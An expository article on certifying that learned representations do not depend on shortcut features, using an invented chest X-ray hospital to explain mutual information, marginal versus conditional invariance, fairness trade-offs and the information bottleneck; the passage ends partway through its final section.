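# Certifying that learned representations do not depend on spurious features

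## What a guarantee of invariance would have to say

The encoder of a trained model converts an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, into a list of numbers called a representation. A classifier, often a small one, then uses the representation to make a prediction. One team may train an encoder, and other teams may build classifiers on its output for tasks that the first team did not anticipate.

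The representation that an encoder learns from chest X-rays may record which scanner took the picture, because the scanner helped to predict the disease in the training data. The scanner is then a shortcut feature, or spurious feature, which means that it predicts the label through a link that may not hold where people use the model. The encoder is invariant to the scanner if the representation does not depend on the scanner. Many training methods aim for invariance, and a large family of them tries to reduce the mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between the representation and the shortcut. It is harder to establish whether any of these methods can guarantee invariance, and doing so requires an exact statement of the guarantee.

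### Shortcut learning

The name "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had discussed under headings such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance falls to random guessing when the positions change, because it learned location rather than shape.

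At least three rules solve the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, which is lower for moons because they are smaller. All three score well on a test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data, so, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, the score does not show which one a model has learned. The same problem occurs with real data, and they describe a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals. High accuracy on held-out data is therefore no evidence of invariance.

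### A running example

Consider an invented hospital, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. X is a chest X-ray, Y is whether the patient has a certain lung disease, S is the type of scanner, portable or fixed, and Z is the representation that the encoder computes from X. Half the patients have the disease. Staff X-ray the sickest patients at the bedside, so 95% of patients with the disease get the portable scanner and 95% of those without it get the fixed one. A shadow on the lung, the true radiological sign, is present in 90% of patients with the disease and absent in 90% of those without it. Among patients with the same disease status, the shadow and the scanner type are unrelated.

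A classifier that uses only the scanner is right 95% of the time at this hospital, and one that uses only the sign is right 90% of the time. Using both does not improve accuracy, because when the two disagree, the scanner is right in about 68% of cases (0.095 against 0.045). The most accurate rule therefore always follows the scanner. At a second hospital, where staff assign scanners without regard to illness, that rule is right half the time, while the sign still gives 90%. A developer who chose the model with the best held-out score at the first hospital would therefore choose the one that does worse at the second.

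### Four quantities

Two variables are independent when the probability of every combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. In the invented hospital, half the patients have the disease and half get the portable scanner, so under independence 25% would have both, but 47.5% do.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is the sum of p × log(1/p), in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) explain it in their textbook *Information Theory* through the game of twenty questions. The smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value lies between the entropy in bits and the entropy plus one. The disease status of a random patient has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the scanner is known, the best guess still has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the entropy drops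 to 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.29 bits.

Mutual information is the size of that drop, I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|S) is the average entropy that remains once S is known. For scanner and disease it is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, or 0.49 nats. Mutual information is useful here because it is zero exactly when the variables are independent and stays the same under any one-to-one recoding of either variable, as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Information measures* prove. An encoder that scrambles the scanner type reversibly therefore doesn't lower the mutual information, though it might reduce a simple correlation to zero.

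The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The portable scanner is used for 95% of patients with the disease and 5% of the others, so the distance between the two groups is 0.90. This distance limits how well any test can guess which distribution a sample came from. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the two error rates of the best possible test add up to one minus the distance. Here both error rates are 5%, so they add up to 0.10.

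Leakage is any statistical dependence of Z on S. Total variation measures it by comparing the distribution of Z among patients on the portable scanner with its distribution among patients on the fixed one. An encoder that outputs only the scanner type leaks everything, with 1 bit of mutual information and a total variation distance of 1. An encoder that outputs only the radiological sign also leaks, because the sign and the scanner agree in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases, when both match the disease or both fail to.

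| Pair in the invented hospital | Agreement | Mutual information | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and disease | 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.90 |
| Sign and disease | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.80 |
| Sign and scanner | 86% | 0.42 bits | 0.72 |

The encoder in the last row captures only what a radiologist would want, yet its output depends on the scanner, though only because the disease is correlated with the scanner. This dependence counts as a fault under marginal invariance (Z is independent of S over all patients) but not under conditional invariance (Z is independent of S among patients with the same Y).

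### Why a guarantee about Z reaches every later user

The data-processing inequality is the reason to check the representation rather than each classifier built on it. If someone computes an output W from Z alone, by any method, with or without added randomness, then I(W;S) ≤ I(Z;S), so W cannot contain more information about the scanner than Z does.

The proof takes a few lines. MIT OpenCourseWare derives it by splitting the information that Z and W jointly hold about S in two ways:

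I(Z,W;S) = I(Z;S) + I(W;S|Z) = I(W;S) + I(Z;S|W)

The term I(W;S|Z) is the information W adds about S once Z is known. It is zero because W was produced from Z alone. I(Z;S|W) cannot be negative, so I(Z;S) is at least as large as I(W;S). Polyanskiy and Wu prove the corresponding result for a wide class of distances between distributions, including total variation.

In the invented hospital, the sign is related to the scanner only through the disease. By the inequality, the sign can therefore hold no more information about the scanner than the disease does (0.71 bits), and no more than the sign holds about the disease (0.53 bits). It actually holds 0.42 bits about the scanner, which is below both limits.

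If I(Z;S) is zero, no later layer or outside user can learn anything about the scanner from Z, however much computing power they have. By the same inequality, if an auditor can predict the scanner from the model's final output, Z must contain at least as much information about the scanner as that output does. The auditor can conclude this without examining Z.

The guarantee holds only if the user works from Z alone, and in practice people can easily break this condition. Suppose half the patients on each scanner are women, and the encoder outputs 1 for men on the portable scanner and women on the fixed one, and 0 for everybody else. Then Z is 1 for half the patients on either scanner, so it is independent of S. But a user who also knows the patient's sex from their file can recover the scanner every time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a hospital that combines a representation with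 its own records, unless whoever gives the guarantee has included those records in Z.

### Where the theory comes from

Researchers on algorithmic fairness worked out most of the mathematics. They want decisions about loans or jobs not to depend on a protected attribute such as sex or race. Their mathematics also applies to spurious features, because the definitions and proofs use only the joint distribution of Z, S and sometimes Y, whether S is a person's sex or a scanner. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) treats fair encodings, image features that do not change with rotation, and the removal of nuisance variables from scientific data as cases of one problem. The distinction between a data producer, who trains and publishes the encoder, and data consumers, who may train anything they like on its output, also comes from fairness research.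 A hospital group that shares an encoder with its members is a data producer.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Developers who say that a representation no longer contains the scanner may have any of three kinds of evidence.

Exact independence is hard to impose on a neural network, so Moyer and colleagues relax it by adding a penalty, λ × I(Z;S), to the ordinary training loss. Here I(Z;S) is the mutual information between the representation Z and the spurious feature S, and λ sets how much weight invariance gets against the original task. The true mutual information is rarely computable, so training uses a substitute, and whether a small penalty is evidence of invariance depends on whether that substitute is an upper or a lower bound. One common substitute is the mutual information neural estimator, which trains a second network to compute a lower bound. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning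 via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) includes it among the methods compared, as a penalty on the dependence between two parts of a representation. A lower bound near zero is compatible with any amount of leakage. Moyer and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training, in which the encoder competes with a classifier that tries to recover S. This procedure aims to reduce mutual information but gives no upper bound on it.

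A failed probe is somewhat better evidence. A probe is a classifier trained, usually after the encoder is finished, to predict S from Z. Success on fresh data shows that the leakage is real, but when a probe fails, Z may still encode the scanner in a form that this probe could not use. Suppose that Z holds two numbers, each positive or negative with equal chance, and that the scanner is portable exactly when their signs match. Logistic regression, a common probe that adds up weighted inputs, will settle on weights of zero and do no better than chance, while a two-level decision tree will identify the scanner without error.

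Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) show in *FARE* how much the choice of classifier can affect measured unfairness on real data. The FARE method trains fair representations with a provable limit on demographic parity distance, the difference between groups in how often a classifier gives a positive answer. On a health dataset with age as the attribute to be ignored, a small neural network trained on one such representation had a distance of 26.2% between the two age groups. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, half for accuracy and half to make the distance as large as possible. Some of those trained only for accuracy had a larger distance than the original network, so testing one type of model had understated the problem. None of the 24 exceeded 39.1%, the limit computed beforehand.

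A certificate is an upper bound on the true leakage, computed from a finite sample, that holds with stated confidence. It has to hold against the best possible classifier of S from Z, even if nobody has trained that classifier yet. The encoder that outputs only the radiological sign has a true total variation distance of 0.72. A certificate of 0.75 for this encoder would be tight, while a certificate of 1 would be correct but vacuous, since no total variation distance can exceed 1.

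### What a certificate has to specify

A complete certificate for a chest X-ray encoder might state that, with 95% confidence, among adults X-rayed at this hospital, no classifier that receives only the representation Z can tell portable from fixed scanners with a balanced accuracy above 55%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two scanner types, so guessing gives 50%. The best possible classifier reaches ½ + ½ × the total variation distance between the distributions of Z for the two scanner types, a formula Jovanović and colleagues use, so a limit of 55% means that the distance is at most 0.10. The 55% can be interpreted only because the certificate also specifies the confidence level, the population, the permitted classifiers, the feature they try to predict and the measure of accuracy.

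A guarantee of invariance would first have to specify the spurious feature, S. A certificate for scanner type gives no assurance about the hospital, the patient's position or a metal marker on the film. Müller and Berens list acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as sources of shortcuts in medical images, and each would need its own S. The guarantee would also have to specify how S is coded, because a representation that does not separate portable from fixed machines may still separate two models of fixed machine.

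The population matters because leakage depends on it as well as on the encoder. The encoder that outputs only the sign has a distance of 0.72 at the first invented hospital and 0 at the second, where scanner and disease are unrelated, even though its weights are the same at both. Jovanović and colleagues require a certificate to be distribution-free, which means that its proof assumes nothing about the shape of the population. The certificate still applies only to the population from which the sample came.

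A guarantee of invariance has to specify the measure of leakage and what that measure averages over. Suppose an encoder fully reveals the scanner, S, for a random 1% of patients and outputs a blank for the rest. Its mutual information with S is 0.01 bits and its total variation distance is 0.01. Both values look negligible because they average over all patients, including the 99% for whom the encoder reveals nothing.

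A guarantee must also specify the class of predictors it covers. A limit on linear classifiers can be useful to someone who controls which models are used downstream and will use only linear ones. A producer who publishes an encoder has no such control, so Jovanović and colleagues ask for a certificate that makes no assumption about the consumer's model.

The confidence level describes how often the bound holds across random draws of the sample. At 95%, a procedure repeated on many fresh samples would give a number below the true leakage at most one time in twenty. Jovanović and colleagues rule out weaker bounds that hold only on average over samples or only as the sample grows without limit. Neither guarantees anything about the one dataset that a hospital has. They also require the procedure to return a value below 1 on real data. For most neural encoders, this is impossible with a finite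 sample without further assumptions.

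## Which independence to ask for

A certificate for the chest X-ray encoder can guarantee marginal invariance, I(Z;S) = 0, or conditional invariance, I(Z;S|Y) = 0. The second quantity is the mutual information within each group of patients who share a label, averaged over the groups. The two conditions conflict whenever disease rates differ between scanners. Which one a developer needs depends on how the data arose and who will use the encoder.

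### Two conditions that exclude each other

Suppose an encoder outputs the disease status, so that Z = Y. At the invented hospital, this Z carries 0.71 bits of information about the scanner. Its demographic parity distance is 0.90, because 95% of patients on the portable scanner get a positive answer and only 5% of those on the fixed one do. Marginal invariance therefore rules out perfect accuracy, while conditional invariance allows it because Z is the same for all patients with the same disease status, whichever scanner was used.

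Under conditional invariance, the encoder still can reveal no more about the scanner than the diagnosis does, by the data-processing inequality. That much leakage is usually acceptable when S is a shortcut but not when S is a secret, so a developer who wants to protect privacy needs the marginal condition.

Imposing both marginal and conditional invariance to be safe would remove all information about the disease from Z. Under conditional invariance, the distribution of Z on each scanner is a mixture of the same two distributions, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. The proportions are 95 to 5 on the portable scanner and 5 to 95 on the fixed one. Marginal invariance requires the two mixtures to be equal, which is possible only if Z has the same distribution in patients with and without the disease.

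In fairness research, the marginal condition on a classifier's predictions is called demographic parity, and the conditional one is called equalized odds. A weaker requirement is accuracy parity, which means equal error rates in the two groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that accuracy parity does not rule out the perfect predictor, but it does not protect against shortcuts either. A classifier that predicts from the scanner alone is wrong for 5% of patients on either machine, so it satisfies accuracy parity exactly.

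### What marginal invariance costs

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates (the share of each group with a positive label).

Suppose the classifier predicts disease for the same share q of patients on each scanner. On the portable scanner 95% of patients have the disease, so the error rate is at least the gap between q and 0.95. On the fixed scanner 5% have it, so the error rate is at least the gap between q and 0.05. These two gaps add up to at least 0.90 for any q. Half the patients are on each scanner, so the overall error is at least 45% and accuracy is at most 55%.

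Relaxing the condition to allow a demographic parity distance of d reduces the lower limit on the summed errors only by d, from 0.90 to 0.90 − d. The classifier that follows the radiological sign has d = 0.72, so its errors must add up to at least 0.18, and they add up to 0.20. Zhao and Gordon prove the same limit with the total variation distance of the representation in place of d, which covers every classifier built on that representation. At the invented hospital, certifying that this distance is at most 0.10 would also prove that no classifier built on Z can diagnose the disease with more than 60% accuracy.

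On real data, the limit may explain little of the error. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from US census records whether a person earned at least $50,000, while ignoring gender. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. A strong adversarial penalty reduced the demographic parity distance from 0.189 to 0.028 but raised the summed error from 0.275 to 0.360. The proven minimum for that network is 0.169. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the distance was 0.032 and the summed error 0.295, so most of the increase in error came with almost no further reduction in the distance.

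Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, state the trade-off in terms of information. They assume that the input determines both Y and S, so that any loss comes from the representation. If I(Z;S) = 0, the most that Z can retain about a binary label is

H(Y) − Δ × H(S)

where Δ is the difference in base rates. With the invented hospital's figures this is 1 − 0.90 × 1 = 0.10 bits, out of the 1 bit in the label. In the other direction, an encoder that keeps everything about the label must leak at least I(S;Y), or 0.71 bits. Zhao and colleagues also treat numerical labels with squared error, where an analogous condition on S leaves at most a share 1 − ρ² of the label's variance explainable, ρ being the correlation between label and shortcut.

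One encoder that reaches the limit of 0.10 bits outputs the disease status of every patient whose scanner is unusual for that status (5% of all patients) and of an equal number chosen at random from the others. It outputs a blank for the remaining 90%. On either scanner, the output Z is "disease" for 5% of patients, "no disease" for 5% and blank for the rest, so Z is independent of S. A classifier that uses Z is right for the 10% of patients whose status is given and for half of the others, so its accuracy is 55%.

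| What the encoder outputs | Distance over all patients | Distance among patients with the same disease status | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease status | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| Radiological sign | 0.72 | 0 | 90% |
| Scanner type | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Disease status for the selected 10% | 0 | 0.95 | 55% |

The last encoder satisfies marginal invariance perfectly but violates conditional invariance almost completely. Among patients with the disease, it gives a status to everyone on the fixed scanner but to only about one in nineteen on the portable one.

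### How the causal structure decides

Accuracy alone does not settle the choice, because a developer could want to give up accuracy that depends on a shortcut. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from what people seem to mean when they say that a feature should not matter. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to S if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, apart from cases of probability zero. Here X(s) is the input that would have arisen if S had been set to s and everything else had stayed the same. The X-ray model would have to make the same prediction for a patient whichever machine took the picture.

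Ordinary data contain only one picture of each patient, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive what it implies for the data that do exist, and the implication depends on the causal structure:

- If the label causes the input, predictions must be independent of S given Y. This is the anti-causal case. A lung disease causes the shadow on the X-ray, so it applies to the running example.
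- If the input causes the label, and S and Y are related through a common cause, predictions must be independent of S over the whole population. Veitch and colleagues use product reviews, where the text of a review causes readers to vote it helpful and the sentiment of the text should not affect the prediction.
- If the input causes the label but the relation between S and Y comes from how cases entered the dataset, the conditional form applies again, provided that S adds nothing of its own to the label.

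The two cases differ in how S relates to the part of the input it does not affect. In the X-ray case, that part is the shadow, which is related to the scanner because both are related to the disease. Among patients with the same disease status, that relation disappears. In the review case, that part is the clarity of the writing, which is unrelated to sentiment across all reviews but becomes related to it among helpful ones. A badly written review that was still voted helpful probably got its votes for another reason, such as a type of product that also attracts positive reviews. Conditioning on the label would then create a dependence between clarity and sentiment.

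A developer therefore has to know where the labels came from. If Y recorded a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray rather than the disease itself, the image would be a cause of the label, and the marginal condition might be the right one.

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the choice matters by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with a penalty on either marginal or conditional dependence. On anti-causal data, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an artificial S. When they switched S in the test texts, the conditional penalty cut the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty. On real clothing reviews with an anti-causal structure, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did. These results come from particular text classifiers, but they show that enforcing the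 wrong independence can do harm.

Conditional invariance can also be too strict. Veitch and colleagues point out that their approach discards useful information when S and the unaffected part of the input share a further common cause. A real hospital would probably have this problem with bedside X-rays. Among patients with the disease, the sickest would be more likely to get the portable scanner and would also have the densest shadows. A conditionally invariant encoder would have to discard part of the evidence of severity. The invented hospital avoids this only because sign and scanner are unrelated there once the disease status is known.

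### Reweighting the population

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, also study the anti-causal case, but they penalise marginal dependence. They can do this because they first weight each training case by P(Y)P(S)/P(Y,S), which imitates a population in which the label and the shortcut are independent. In the invented hospital, a patient with the disease gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, if scanned on the portable scanner, and 0.25/0.025, or 10, if scanned on the fixed one. The reweighted data look like the second invented hospital, where scanner and disease are unrelated, so marginal invariance no longer conflicts with accuracy.

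The method needs some patients in every combination of disease and scanner, and a few of those patients may receive most of the total weight. Makar and colleagues tried it on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the shortcut. They selected training data in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia, then tested on data in which half of each sex did. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. An ordinary network scored 0.62, weighting alone 0.69, the unweighted marginal penalty 0.70, the conditional penalty 0.71, and weighting with the marginal penalty 0.75.

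The last figure is surprising, since the conditional penalty fits the causal structure. Makar and colleagues conjecture that this penalty is harder to estimate because it requires splitting each small batch of training data by label before comparing the scanner groups, or here the sexes. A conditional certificate has a similar difficulty, as it requires enough cases in the rarest combination of label and shortcut.

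### Why the conditional kind survives a change of hospital

Conditional invariance is attractive for deployed models because it does not depend on how often each scanner accompanies the disease. For any hospital, the distribution of Z among patients with a given disease status is

P(Z|Y) = Σₛ P(Z|Y,S=s) × P(S=s|Y)

If Z is independent of S given Y, the term P(Z|Y,S=s) is the same for every s. The weights P(S=s|Y) add up to one, so P(Z|Y) equals that term whatever the weights are at a given hospital. Any classifier built on Z therefore keeps its error rate among patients with the disease and among those without it. If the disease is also equally common at both hospitals, overall accuracy stays the same. This is why the sign-based classifier does as well at the second invented hospital as at the first.

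Marginal invariance is not stable in this way. The encoder that outputs the disease status of a selected 10% has a total variation distance of 0 at the first hospital. At the second, it outputs "no disease" for 50% of patients on the portable scanner and about 3% of those on the fixed one, so its distance is 0.47.

The argument assumes that P(Z|Y,S) stays fixed. This would fail if the second hospital had a newer scanner that made shadows fainter. Such shifts after deployment require new measurements. Veitch and colleagues make a comparable assumption when they prove that, in the anti-causal case, the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data remains the best such predictor after the relation between S and Y changes.

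### Independent of the shortcut, but still changed by it

The conditions that Veitch and colleagues derive are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. A small example shows how wide the gap can be. Let S be 0 for the fixed scanner and 1 for the portable one. Let B be an image detail that is 0 or 1 with equal chance and is unrelated to scanner and disease. The encoder outputs Z = S XOR B, which is 1 when exactly one of S and B is 1.

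| S | B | Z | Z if the other scanner had been used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This encoder has the same form as the one that hid the scanner behind the patient's sex, with B in place of sex, and again I(Z;S) = 0. Because B is also unrelated to the disease, I(Z;S|Y) = 0 as well. Yet switching the scanner changes Z for every patient, so the encoder fails counterfactual invariance despite passing both tests of statistical independence.

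A classifier that is given only Z gets no information about the scanner here, so a certificate of zero leakage would be correct. But a patient's score could still change because a different machine was free that day. The independence could also fail at another hospital. If B were 1 for 80% of patients there, Z would be 1 for 80% of patients on the fixed scanner and 20% on the portable one, a distance of 0.60.

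Requiring marginal independence after reweighting also allows an encoder that conditional invariance rules out. Replacing B with disease status Y gives Z = S XOR Y, which is independent of the scanner S in the reweighted population but determines the scanner among patients with the same disease status.

Establishing causal invariance requires pairs of inputs that differ only in S, or a trustworthy way to produce them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) produces such pairs for text, again in the anti-causal setting. In its example, the task is to predict a person's occupation from a biography, and the shortcut is gender. The method instructs a language model to rewrite only the names, pronouns and other parts that express gender. Conclusions from these pairs depend on the rewriting leaving everything else unchanged, which no independence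 test on the original texts can confirm.

### Encoding a shortcut and using it

A model may encode the scanner in Z while its final classifier ignores it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed how much this distinction can matter on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. An ordinarily trained network averaged 98.1% accuracy, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then kept the encoder fixed and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9%, while the mean fell to 94.2%.

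The encoder's weights were the same before and after, so the background leaked into Z to the same extent. Only the weight that the last layer gave to each feature changed. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that those weights were at fault, not the features.

Another experiment showed a limit to this conclusion. Each input joined two pictures, a simple digit as the shortcut and a harder image as the true feature. When the digit matched the label in every training example and the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck, retraining the last layer could not recover the true feature well, because retraining can only use what the encoder has learned.

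Later work mostly extended the finding. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues found in 2022 that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues removed the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the model did badly. Lee and colleagues found that the best layers to retrain depend on how the data have changed and are not always the last.

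Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, made almost the same observation but drew the opposite conclusion. They took a classifier that predicts hair colour from celebrity photographs, with gender as the shortcut, froze its encoder, and fine-tuned the last layer on resampled data. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 19 percentage points although the features had not changed. They concluded that accuracy can improve while bias remains in the representation, so they measure I(Z;S|Y) directly.

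Their results support the warning. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, raised accuracy in that group from 53.2% to 77.6%, but estimated conditional leakage hardly changed, falling from 0.435 to 0.409. Adding a penalty on that leakage lowered the estimate to 0.045 and raised worst-group accuracy to 85.4%. The low estimate is not a certificate, because it comes from the mutual information neural estimator.

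### Certifying predictions or representations

These findings make a case for certifying predictions rather than the representation. Patients are affected by the diagnosis, and an encoder that records the scanner does them no harm if the classifier ignores that information. Predictions are also much easier to check. A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so an auditor can count how often each occurs on each scanner within each disease group, whereas a representation may consist of hundreds of continuous numbers. Some training methods already constrain predictions. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2023) penalises the conditional mutual information between a model's predictions and those of a much simpler model, on the assumption that the simple model has picked up the shortcut.

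But other people may reuse the representation. If a new last layer can stop a model from relying on the background, another can make it rely on the background again. A hospital that trains its own classifier on a shared encoder, using records in which scanner and disease are correlated, may well get a classifier that relies on the scanner. A limit on the leakage of Z covers that classifier, but a certificate for the original predictions does not.

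The choice therefore depends on what the developer releases. If users see only a diagnostic model's predictions, a conditional guarantee on those predictions is enough to keep its error rates stable when scanner use changes. A developer who releases an encoder needs a guarantee on Z, and a conditional guarantee holds only for the label it conditions on. An encoder that is conditionally invariant given lung disease may still lead to unstable error rates when used to detect broken ribs. The developer can certify each intended label separately, or ask for marginal invariance and accept the loss of accuracy on every label that the scanner helps to predict.

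## Why compressing the input does not by itself remove a shortcut

Enforcing marginal or conditional invariance directly requires a developer to name the shortcut and record it for the training cases. The information bottleneck seems to avoid this requirement by training a representation Z to retain as little as possible about the input X while still predicting the label Y. This compression can remove features that have nothing to do with the label, but it may well keep a shortcut such as the scanner, because the shortcut predicts the label in the training data.

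### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a problem in data compression. The standard theory of lossy compression needs a function that specifies which errors matter, and for a signal such as speech nobody knows the right one. They instead used a second variable to define what is relevant. The relevant part of a recording is whatever it reveals about the transcript if the aim is speech recognition, or about the speaker if the aim is to identify who is talking. For a chest X-ray, the second variable is the disease label Y.

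The encoder should then maximise

I(Z;Y) − β × I(X;Z)

The first term rewards information about the label Y, and the second penalizes each bit retained about the input by β. At β = 0 the encoder can copy the X-ray. When β is large enough, the best encoder gives the same output for every patient. (Tishby and colleagues attach β to the other term, so in their paper a larger β means less compression.) The shortcut S does not appear in the objective, and information about the input is useful only if it helps predict Y.

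### The variational version

Neither term is easy to compute for images. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced each with a bound that a neural network can optimise. Their noisy encoder computes the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution for each input, then draws Z at random from it.

For the first term, a second network q(y|z) predicts the label from Z. The average of log q(y|z), plus the entropy of the label, is never more than I(Z;Y), so ordinary classifier training raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second term, they choose a fixed reference distribution r(z), usually a standard Gaussian, and use

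I(X;Z) ≤ average over x of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. I(X;Z) is the same average with r(z) replaced by the true overall distribution of Z. The bound holds because no other reference distribution makes the average smaller. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, show that the bound exceeds I(X;Z) by exactly the divergence between the true distribution of Z and r(z).

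This penalty is also an upper bound on leakage. The scanner can affect Z only through X, so I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;Z) by the data-processing inequality. Apart from sampling error in the average, the penalty therefore limits leakage for every shortcut, including those nobody has identified.

The limit is far too large to be useful. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues reduced the error from 1.38% to 1.13%, and their best results came when the penalty was between 10 and 100 bits. Scanner type has an entropy of 1 bit, so an encoder limited to 10 bits can still store it. Lowering the penalty enough to exclude scanner type would also remove information about the disease, because an encoder limited to 0.1 bits about X can hold at most 0.1 bits about the disease.

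### Why the noise is necessary

Many encoders add no noise, and for them I(X;Z) may not be useful. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in noise-free networks with common activation functions such as tanh, I(X;Z) is infinite when X is continuous. When X is one of n equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) is log n whatever the weights. For 1,024 X-rays, that is 10 bits both before and after training.

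This matters for a well-known claim that ordinary training compresses the input without any penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first fit the labels and later compress their representations. According to *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023), Saxe and colleagues argued in 2019 that these results depended on the set-up and did not hold in general.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the earlier experiments had tracked clustering. Researchers had sorted the network's activations into bins and calculated mutual information from the binned values. The calculated value falls as inputs of the same class move closer together and share bins. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise inside the network to make I(X;Z) meaningful and found evidence that compression and good performance on new data may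 not be causally related.

An auditor with a noise-free encoder can therefore learn little from I(X;Z). The leakage, I(Z;S), does not have this problem because it cannot exceed the entropy of S.

### A guarantee for nuisances

The strongest result in favour of compression comes from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They define a nuisance N as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). For any sufficient representation and any nuisance, they prove that

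I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

A representation that holds few bits beyond those the label requires has little room for nuisances. The proof has four steps:

1. Y and N can influence Z only through X, so I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(X;Z).
2. The left side splits into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
3. Because N is independent of Y, knowing N cannot reduce the information that Z holds about Y, so I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y).
4. Because Z is sufficient, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and rearranging gives the bound.

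The scanner is a nuisance at the second invented hospital, where it is unrelated to the disease. Suppose an X-ray contains only the shadow on the lung and the scanner type. An encoder that outputs both has I(X;Z) = 2 bits, and I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits, so the bound allows up to 1.47 bits of leakage. The true leakage is 1 bit. An encoder that outputs only the shadow is still sufficient and has I(X;Z) = 1 bit, which lowers the bound to 0.47 bits. Its true leakage is zero. Minimising I(X;Z) among sufficient representations would therefore correctly select the shadow-only encoder.

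Achille and Soatto also show that there is always some nuisance for which the bound is tight to within H(Y|X). If the input determines the label, H(Y|X) is zero, so a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances exactly when it is as compressed as possible.

Even in this favourable case, varying β may not trace out the whole trade-off between compression and prediction. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that it does not when the input determines the label, and that trivial solutions exist at every point of the trade-off. For instance, if an X-ray determined the disease, an encoder could output the disease status for a random half of patients and a blank for the rest. Its output would hold 0.5 bits about the X-ray and the same amount about the disease, and no encoder limited to 0.5 bits about the X-ray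 could retain more about the disease.

### Why the guarantee fails for a shortcut

At the first hypothetical hospital, the scanner type S predicts the disease Y, and step 3 of the proof no longer holds. If an encoder outputs only the scanner type, its output Z contains 0.71 bits of information about the disease. Z adds no information about the disease once S is known, so I(Z;Y|S) is zero.

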